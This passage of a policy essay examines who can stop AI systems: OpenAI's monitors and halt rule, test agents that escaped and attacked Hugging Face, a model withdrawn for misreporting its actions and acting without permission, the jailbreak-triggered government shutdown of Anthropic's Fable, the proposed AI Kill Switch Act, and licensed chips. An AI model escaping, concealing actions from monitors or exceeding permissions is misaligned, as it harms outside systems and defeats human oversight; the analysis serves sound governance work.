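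Perez's finding therefore holds for OpenAI's frameworks but no longer for its practice. The 30-minute rule and the central service cover models that are already running. But OpenAI introduced them in announcements, and in August it promised to combine its new safeguards in a revised framework. Until it does, outsiders have no single text they can use to check whether the company has kept to its rules.

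A company that sets its own shutdown condition can also change it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics faulted the decision in a November public statement organized by the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

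OpenAI announced its revision of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that the company's models were then approaching or crossing the old document's thresholds. There is an innocent explanation for the timing, even though it looks suspicious. Much of the text dated from 2023, and the summer's worst incident happened during a test, long before the release decisions that the framework mainly governed. A company that could not change its rules would have been stuck with thresholds for the wrong danger. The changes OpenAI has described so far are also stricter than the rules they replace.

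The same freedom to act without an outsider's consent let OpenAI tighten its rules and Anthropic loosen its own. A promise to pause matters most when keeping it would let rivals get ahead, which is also when a company has the most reason to amend it. OpenAI seems to accept that no company can solve this alone. It says in a policy statement that it will press for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

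### Judging its own trigger

Even a fixed rule needs someone to decide whether its condition has been met. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, informed but not dictated by test results. A company that wanted to avoid a pause could give more weight to the reassuring tests. The 30-minute rule has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because the research team has an interest in the run and is one of the three that decide whether the alarm is false.

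OpenAI's answer is to lean towards caution when the evidence is unclear. It reports treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. It did so with Astra, tightening its controls after finding that the model *may* have critical capabilities. The safety and security teams receive the same alert as the researchers. It is also hard to see who else could judge an alert in half an hour, since an outside official would first have to learn what the experiment was.

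Speed is a good reason to let the company make the first decision, but an outsider could still check that decision afterwards. The September guidelines would make this easier, since they recommend storing records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter. An outsider with access to those records could see whether staff had dismissed an alarm too readily. For now, outsiders depend largely on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI did disclose its slow response in September, which is some evidence of good faith, but nobody outside can tell how many alarms its staff have wrongly dismissed. CIOL notes that the company has given no figures for how often it uses the central service or how many halts followed false alerts.

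### Who pays for a stop

A company that halts its own system bears nearly all the cost of doing so, while much of the harm from continuing may fall on others. Suppose a pause would cost the company 10, and continuing has a 20% chance of causing harm worth 100. The expected harm is 20, so the pause is worthwhile. But if the company would pay for only 30% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected loss is 6, and it saves money by continuing. With these numbers, the company gains from pausing only if it expects to pay for more than half of the harm.

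The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, thinks OpenAI treats its training as something that must happen and tries to keep incidents to a minimum, when it should train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. thezvi would accept small risks if the expected damage stayed well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI did pay. But the company could not fully compensate people for a catastrophe that exceeded its means, so liability protects least against the greatest harms.

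However, companies have made sacrifices for safety. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to produce their output. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi describes how OpenAI took a misbehaving internal model offline to build new safeguards, and quotes an OpenAI employee who said that the model was "well loved" and that removing it slowed the company's own work. Around the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

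The cancelled release is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that deceives its users is a poor product, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and the company hoped to train later models from the same base. The two pauses are stronger evidence, since they delayed the company's most advanced work over risks that fell partly on outsiders. But both followed escapes, and a harder test would be whether a company gives up a profitable model over a danger that has not yet embarrassed it.

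### When the company does not notice

All the company's advantages depend on it monitoring what its system does. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an internal research model with reduced safeguards. Some 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test joined an attack on Hugging Face, running code on dozens of its servers and obtaining login credentials. Hugging Face's security team, using its own AI agents, detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

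OpenAI was in the best position to see what the agents were doing, but it had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behavior during these tests, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports. It had focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest, mainly frontier training runs and models used inside the company. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal.

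OpenAI has since replayed the agents' recorded behavior to its current monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. Under the current rules, staff would then have had 30 minutes to clear the alert before the central service cut off the agents' output, which would have taken up to 35 seconds. The output would therefore have stopped about an hour after the agents got out. This supports the claim that an attentive company can act before anyone else could. But OpenAI ran the replay itself, on an incident it had already studied closely, and the next incident may look different.

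The monitors have some protection against unfamiliar behavior. The first-stage detectors look for known warning signs, so OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag to a second model for review. If an agent's misconduct were spread over 20 unflagged stretches of activity, each with an independent 5% chance of selection, the second model would review at least one of them about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), though it would still have to recognize the misconduct. In the September escape, the monitors caught a real case within 15 minutes.

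Hugging Face could block the intrusion on its own servers, but it could not stop the agents, which were running on OpenAI's servers. It could not have known to ask OpenAI to stop them either, because for four days OpenAI itself did not know the agents were its own.

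## The case for a public power to order a shutdown

US law did not require OpenAI to be able to halt the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it gave no public official clear power to order a halt. Supporters of new legislation would require the largest developers to keep a working shutdown mechanism and would let the government order its use.

Supporters of a public shutdown power mainly argue that a company has a financial reason to keep its system running, whereas a government has no sales at stake. A government can also impose the same shutdown on every company, so none falls behind its rivals by complying. It may also learn of dangers from intelligence agencies or other firms. In Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company, argues that the public "shouldn't have to trust that company's word that it can pull the plug".

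Even critics of how the government has used its influence so far accept that it needs this power. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi condemned the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, but wrote that the White House must be able to demand a model's withdrawal for a good reason and deserves some deference when it claims an emergency. Anthropic also accepted that the government needs such a power. The remaining questions are what should trigger an order, who should check it and how a system returns to service. In June the government had to answer them without a law designed for the purpose.

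### A shutdown by export rule

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The company's relations with the government were already poor. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government had labeled it a supply-chain risk. It had also given access to Mythos, its most capable line of models, to about 50 organizations beyond the 111 that officials had approved. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

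Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It told Anthropic. On June 11 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called the administration too. Events moved quickly on June 12 (times are Eastern):

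- Early in the day, an official says, the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable.
- At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", and offered no details.
- At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a government license before any user abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could have access to either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties.
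- By about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign before the demand that it considered Fable a threat.

The letter restricted only foreigners, but US export rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in the United States, so the restriction covered some of Anthropic's own staff. The general shutdown that followed was intended. A US official told Axios, for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realizing that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

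The government therefore used an export rule to get a general shutdown. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that Congress never designed for AI systems the public uses over the internet. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech. Nobody tested these arguments in court. thezvi thought Anthropic could plausibly have won but was in no position to sue.

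### Two views of the same bypass

The letter gave no specific reason for the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

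Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had only asked questions that defenders ordinarily ask. Other cybersecurity specialists wrote in an open letter that leading models from rival companies had the same weakness.

An administration official replied that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level Mythos had set. This partly explains why the two sides were addressing different questions. Anthropic was showing that this bypass had produced nothing dangerous, while the government had reason to worry about the next one, because only Fable's safeguards keep the public from using the hacking skills it shares with Mythos 5. Anthropic answered that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden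 abilities.

On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better case about the bypass. But the company took about two weeks to reach its detailed findings, and an official who fears a serious attack may have only hours to decide. A person familiar with the government's thinking blamed the company for a "lack of seriousness" and said it could have avoided the order by promptly fixing the problem or pausing the model. thezvi, who concluded that the supposed jailbreak amounted to asking the model to "fix this code", still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down. Even a mistaken emergency order can be defensible if the government must then produce its evidence quickly and someone independent reviews it, though in June no law required either step.

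### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by June 14, but two days later the talks had reached an impasse. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the company argued that it had already solved the problem, but the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, found its first changes inadequate. Several agency heads then approved further changes one by one.

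On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Anthropic says its new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. It also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's account that CAISI had sent the company back to do more.

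In some respects this was a sensible way to end a shutdown. The company fixed a specific fault, government specialists tested the fix, and access returned first to a small group. But nobody had set the conditions in advance. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's published commitments go well beyond fixing the bypass and include earlier government access to future models, dedicated staff for joint research, and a share of the company's computing power for government testing. These may be good ideas, and the company presents them as partly a continuation of earlier work, but a company whose main product is offline is in a weak position to refuse such requests.

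Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Perez notes that OpenAI complied under protest, although the request rested only on voluntary agreements. An executive order from earlier that month had explicitly not authorized mandatory licensing of new models. One person told Axios that the June letter had created a licensing regime anyway, because companies would no longer dare to defy the White House.

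Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer, and it has begun drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its four criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same work. If the scale had been published by June, both sides could have based their arguments on it. But if governments used it to decide when to order a shutdown, the companies facing the shutdown would have written the test.

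### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

On July 23, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. The bill would give the power to order a shutdown to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

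It covers a company that operates an AI system, offers it to others through an online service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Developing the system must also have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Personal, academic and noncommercial uses are exempt. The Secretary would revise these definitions every year.

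Within 90 days of the bill's enactment, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference, so that the model produces no more output
- cut off users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky
- shut the system down

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

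An emergency order requires a "covered incident". There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorized access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model

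Companies would have 15 days to report such an incident. Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The order must be proportionate to the incident, and the company must carry it out "as soon as practicable". Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers and could not shut a system down itself, as Anadolu Agency points out. The company must also preserve the weights and operating records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The department would check compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress on the incident and the reasons for the order.

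A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. These are improvements on June, when Anthropic had no set way to bring a challenge and no date by which it could expect an answer.

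The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. A system that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day, so its owner could not afford to defy an order for long. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from one system would earn more than the $20 million daily fine, but the Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could take the company to court.

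### Incidents the bill might miss

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind the June order and the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill's wording makes both claims doubtful.

All four kinds of incident must take place outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", but the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test of OpenAI's models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill covers systems a company offers to others, whereas the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the exclusion ended when the agents escaped. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the reply does not address unreleased models. A company could therefore keep a highly capable system for its own use indefinitely without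 coming under the law.

The exclusion protects testing. Developers deliberately provoke dangerous behavior in tests to find it, and they might test less if every alarming result could bring a shutdown. Limiting the exclusion to behavior that stays within the test environment would still protect testing, and would make clear that an escape could lead to a shutdown order.

The June case fits even less well. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, but the model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or killed anyone. To issue an order, the Secretary would have had to argue that a model answering a forbidden question was pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The revenue test would have been another obstacle, because Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025. On a literal reading, the bill would not cover it before 2027, though the Secretary could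 close this gap by revising the definitions.

The trigger is also narrower than some supporters suggest. In the press release from Lieu's office, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says the government could act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Under the bill, credible risk affects only which abilities companies may have to maintain, and an emergency order requires an incident that has already occurred. Concealment and loss of control count as incidents even if they do no damage, so the government need not wait for a disaster. But it could not issue an order on the basis of test results showing that a model would help users build a weapon.

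The bill also sets no expiry date for a shutdown order and doesn't specify what the company must show to have it lifted. The government could draw out the negotiations, as it did in June, unless the court intervened. Outsiders might find it hard to judge who was right, because under the bill, freedom-of-information requests wouldn't cover nonpublic information that companies submit. The transparency that Anthropic asked for would depend on the report to Congress and on any court case.

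In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists 12 cosponsors by October 19, two of them Republicans. Lieu said on November 9 that Congress could pass the bill in the "lame duck" session, before the new Congress takes over in January. If it doesn't, he will be in a good position to try again, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-ranking post on November 18. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that lawmakers had not agreed on any federal framework for AI when Lieu introduced the bill.

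### Stop powers in other laws

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in only seven: the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. The other 33 either don't mention stopping or mention it without legal force. Of the seven, only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four apply to a service or to somebody's right to use it. Under California's law, for example, a provider that learns a customer has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated must revoke that customer's license within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

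The table compares the main stop powers, including three proposals that are not law.

| Law or proposal | Who may order or make the stop | Trigger | What stops | Who decides on restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident | Output, access or the whole system | Not stated |
| California S.B. 1047 (vetoed 2024) | The developer | Conditions the developer sets in advance | Training, the model and any versions the developer controls | The developer, by default |
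| EU AI Act, article 14 | The person the deployer assigns to oversee the system | That person's judgment | A high-risk system in operation | The deployer, by default |
| EU AI Act, article 26 | The deployer | Reason to think that normal use presents a risk | The deployer's own use | The deployer, by default |
| EU AI Act, articles 79 to 83 | National market authorities | A risk, or a continuing breach of formal rules | Sale of the system, or its use through a recall | Not stated |
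| EU AI Act, article 93 | European Commission | The Commission's discretion | Availability of a general-purpose model | Not stated |
| Korea, emergency shutdown | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The system and its services | Not stated |
| Vietnam, AI law | State agencies; developers and providers must also act | A serious incident | The system | Not stated |
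| China, 2023 and 2026 measures | Regulators; providers must also act | Refusal to correct a breach, serious circumstances, or a major security threat | The service, or the flow of illegal content | Not stated |
| UK amendment (proposed) | The government | A dire emergency | AI models and data centers | Not reported |

The EU has the most provisions, but none lets a public authority press the stop button that the law requires. Article 14 makes the provider of a high-risk system build in a stop button or something similar that halts it "in a safe state", a term the law does not define. National authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system, but they may have to give it up to 15 working days to comply before taking measures themselves. Under article 82 they can also act against a system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous, which few of the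 other laws allow. The Commission can back its power over general-purpose models with a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Korea's law appears to create the strongest shutdown power. Any agency head can request a shutdown to prevent imminent harm, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency might request a shutdown from a company that cannot carry one out. Perez doubts that a power spread across the central government, with no institution organized to use it, could work in a real emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds only a power to order an end to a violation, and only after an investigation.

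In Perez's view, Vietnam's law allocates responsibility more completely than any other national law. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can require a suspension without waiting for the company to fail to act. During a transitional period, the agencies can also suspend older systems that they judge to pose a risk of serious harm. China's rules mainly serve to control information. Regulators usually warn a provider and order corrections before they suspend its service. The 2026 measures on AI companions and similar services set most fines at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000).

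California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers, and in some circumstances the operators of large computing clusters, to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but it gave no official the power to order one. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to the Cybersecurity and Resilience Bill in May 2026 that, according to Computer Weekly, would let the government turn off data centers as well as models. This would extend shutdown powers to the servers on which AI systems run, which no law in Perez's survey covers. The government could then stop a foreign company's model from running in Britain, though not from serving British users from abroad.

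A common weakness is that governments depend on companies to tell them when to act. Perez found only two risk-based triggers that do not rely on the company's own judgment: Korea's imminent-harm trigger and Vietnam's transitional power. California and New York require large developers to report serious incidents, within 24 hours if a life is in immediate danger, but neither gives the office that receives the report power to stop the system. The AI Kill Switch Act does better because it lets the Secretary demand documents and testimony, but its 15-day reporting deadline is very long for an emergency.

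Perez also found that none of the 40 instruments specifies who may authorize a return to service, or on what evidence. A law can settle this. For example, the PAUSE Act, an unsuccessful Californian bill, would have silenced a companion chatbot after a user's second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation and decided what to do. The moderator would have worked for the chatbot's operator, so the decision would have stayed with the company, but the law would have specified who made it.

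### Objections to a government switch

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes several objections in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum instead of competing to be safer. His worry has some basis, because the bill sets no time limit for carrying out a stop, so a company could comply with a mechanism far slower than the 35 seconds OpenAI already achieves in its research. But nothing in the bill prevents a company from doing more, and a minimum would be an improvement for a developer with no working mechanism. The Secretary could also raise the standard each year.

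He also considers it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. Marlin, who supports the bill in principle, calls detection "the real bottleneck", since nobody can shut down something they haven't detected. Both are right about fast incidents. In June about nine hours passed between the government's first deadline call and the loss of access. A public order is more useful when a danger lasts for days and the company refuses to act on it. The officials say they faced this situation on June 12, after hours of persuasion had failed.

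Foreign systems are a harder problem. Thierer notes that US law does not govern Chinese AI, and he warns that stricter rules at home could put American developers at a disadvantage. Marlin adds that criminals can run foreign models, or models that anyone can download, which no US order can reach. In the June case, for example, Kimi K2.7 could do everything in Amazon's report and remained available while Fable was offline. A national shutdown power can therefore do little about an ability that is already widespread, but it can do more about a system running out of control on one company's servers or an ability that only a few companies' models have.

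Supporters argue that safety need not slow American companies down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast," meaning that customers will trust a system with more important work if they know somebody can stop it. This argument is plausible for the duty to maintain a switch but less convincing for the government's power to use it, because businesses that had built Fable into their products lost the model for nearly three weeks through no fault of their own.

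Thierer's most serious objection is that the power could be misused. He calls a government kill switch over an information technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused", and sees a conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Congress considered a similar switch for the internet in 2010, but the sponsors gave up, partly because people feared giving the government so much control. The June order did little to calm such fears, because it rested partly on Anthropic's attitude, and an order of that kind could easily become a punishment. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), administration officials complain that Anthropic had failed to "honor" an executive order on cybersecurity and had not taken the matter seriously.

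The best reply is that the government has already shut down a model without any such law. A statute would at least tie the power to listed incidents, require a proportionate response and give the company a date for its appeal. But the AI Kill Switch Act would leave the export rules as they are, so an official could avoid its conditions by sending another letter like the one in June. To protect companies from arbitrary orders, Congress would also have to prevent the government from using export controls to shut down a model for domestic users.

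Marlin also warns that a shutdown button at every major AI company would attract people who wanted to steal it, fake an order or demand a ransom. Because each company would keep its own mechanism, a single theft could not turn off every system. However, the bill does not specify how a company should check that an order is genuine, and a company facing a $20 million daily fine might be reluctant to spend time checking.

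### Asking a court to halt development

People can also ask a court to order a stop. On November 12, 2026, Claims Journal reported, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders, who have warned that the technology could threaten humanity.

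This goes much further than any of the powers in the table, since it would halt a whole line of research at five companies because of what future models might do. It also has to rely on a law that legislators did not write for AI, as the Commerce Department did in June, but here the companies can answer the evidence in open court before a judge imposes anything. A lawsuit is therefore a fairer way to decide whether development should continue, but it is usually a slow way to stop a system already doing damage. American judges have issued emergency orders against botnets, networks of computers that criminals have hijacked. Even then, Perez points out, investigators first have to detect the threat, work out how to interrupt it and obtain the order, and the harm may continue until they do.

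## The case for dividing the switch among several parties

An order to halt an AI model reaches only the company that runs it. At PocketOS, stopping the model would not have recalled a deletion command that had already reached Railway, which hosted the database. Some researchers therefore want several parties to share the power to stop an AI system. Sharing it would also prevent a company protecting its revenue, or an official annoyed with that company, from making the decision alone.

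Some proposals have every firm involved share the duty to carry out a stop. Others build the stop into the processors and divide the keys, or have several governments decide together.

### A duty for every firm that controls a part

Perez calls his version plural interruptibility. He thinks someone could halt an agent at any of six places, from the model to the power supply, and different firms usually control these. He would require each firm to keep a working means of stopping its own part and to use it when ordered. A regulator could then have the authority to order a stop, while the firms had the means to carry it out. Before an agent went into service, a common plan for interrupting it would bind everyone whose cooperation a stop required.

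He would also give the agency that oversees a system emergency power over firms that no stop law now covers, such as compute providers and operators of the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. An order would have to name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, and limit disruption to other users. Unlike an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, it would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and it would state the conditions for resuming service and who may certify that the firm has met them.

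The EU AI Act already divides responsibility, but mostly by requiring firms to notify each other. A deployer that suspends a risky system must tell the provider and the authorities, and a provider that takes corrective action must tell its distributors and deployers. Perez observes that the Act sets the order in which the parties are told of a problem, but not the order in which they act. Nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. The duty to act can also move to a firm that is less able to stop the system, because a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system becomes its legal provider even if the original developer still runs the model.

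*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account or restrict its use of processors without new technology. But the customer can move to a cloud company in another country, and cloud companies have no such control over a firm that owns its processors.

In *Building an Off Switch for AI*, the economist Gillian Hadfield (2023) proposes involving many more parties through a national register of AI models and a ban on selling, buying or giving away the use of any unregistered model. If the agency running the register removed a model, every customer would have to stop using it. Customers would check the register themselves, as employers check work permits, so the government would need few inspectors. However, a single agency would still decide which models to remove, and a company could keep running a deregistered model for its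 own purposes.

### The volunteers who fought Conficker

A stop that needs many parties is hard to coordinate, as security experts found when they fought the Conficker worm. Conficker began infecting Windows computers in November 2008 and eventually linked millions of them into a network that its author could have used for an attack. Every day the worm generated a new list of internet addresses, at first 250 of them, where infected computers looked for instructions. To cut the author off, somebody had to register or block every address before the author could use it. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organizations that run the internet's address system formed a group to do this.

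In March 2009, the group failed to register three addresses, mainly through human error, and infected computers used them to fetch a new version of the worm. Nearly a million computers updated. From April 1, the new version generated 50,000 addresses a day. The group had less than three weeks to arrange the blocking with more than 100 countries, and it largely succeeded. Its members thought their greatest success was that the author never gained control of the network, and their greatest failure was that millions of computers remained infected.

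The group had no power over its members. It "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do" because they would quit, one member told The Rendon Group. Most were volunteers, many with full-time jobs, and some burned out. A few thought two or three paid staff could have prevented some of the errors. The US government took little part. Many members still defended the loose structure because it kept rival companies working together and let the group adapt when the worm changed.

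Perez concludes that voluntary cooperation is a precarious basis for stopping AI systems. A legal duty to help would deal with firms that refuse, but would do less to prevent mistakes. If a stop needed ten firms to act, and each did so 99% of the time, it would succeed only about 90% of the time. Opponents of the Conficker worm also had weeks to organize, but firms facing an agent that can do its damage in seconds would need to agree beforehand who does what.

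### Chips that stop without a license

A regulator cannot send a stop order to a processor if it doesn't know where the processor is, or if the owner has disconnected it from the internet. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes AI chips that stop by themselves unless somebody keeps renewing their permission to run. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block would control a simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the routing of data:

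1. When the chip is switched on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its operation is locked.
2. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to whoever authorizes the chip's use, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authorizer approves, it uses a secret key to sign a license that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built permanently into its circuits. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
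5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. When none is left, the block stops working until it receives another license.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old license. The public key can verify a signature but cannot produce one, so an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret to steal. The attacker would instead have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip.

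Perez points out that licensed chips would reverse the usual default. Today a system runs until someone, often the company itself, orders it to stop. With licensed chips, the company would have to renew its permission regularly, so it could no longer keep a system running just by deciding that nothing was wrong. Perez adds that much depends on who decides about renewals and on what evidence. Petrie leaves that decision outside the design, but mentions national regulators or the members of an international agreement as possible authorizers.

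Licensing would be a slow way to stop a system. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that a broken connection does not interrupt legitimate work, but a chip could then keep running for days after the authorizer decided not to renew. The basic design also permits or blocks all work on a chip, so refusing a license to a data center would halt a hospital's software along with a dangerous agent on the same chips. Petrie suggests licenses for particular models or tasks, but leaves them to future work.

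### What exists and what is only a proposal

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical, but some of the parts exist. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes a simpler design in which one security module on each chip checks for a current license from the manufacturer or a regulator. iPhones already use similar technology to block unauthorized apps, and Google uses it to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. Some commercial hardware also needs a license to operate.

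These products are not designed to resist a well-funded attacker who has physical possession of the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to add adequate protection. In the meantime, manufacturers could send early versions of the license to exported chips as a firmware update, and inspectors could look for signs of tampering. Petrie expects old chips to remain in use for years, so even a perfect new chip would take time to have an effect. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats licensing as an option for the future, in case the risks come to justify it or governments need to deal with buyers they don't trust.

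Congress is closer to requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported on December 4, 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, which contains this requirement, to the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed. A version that a House committee passed in March also told the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Tracking would not stop a chip, but CNAS expects that regulators running a licensing system would have to know who owns each chip, and they would need something like tracking to do that.

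### Whether the lock would itself be a danger

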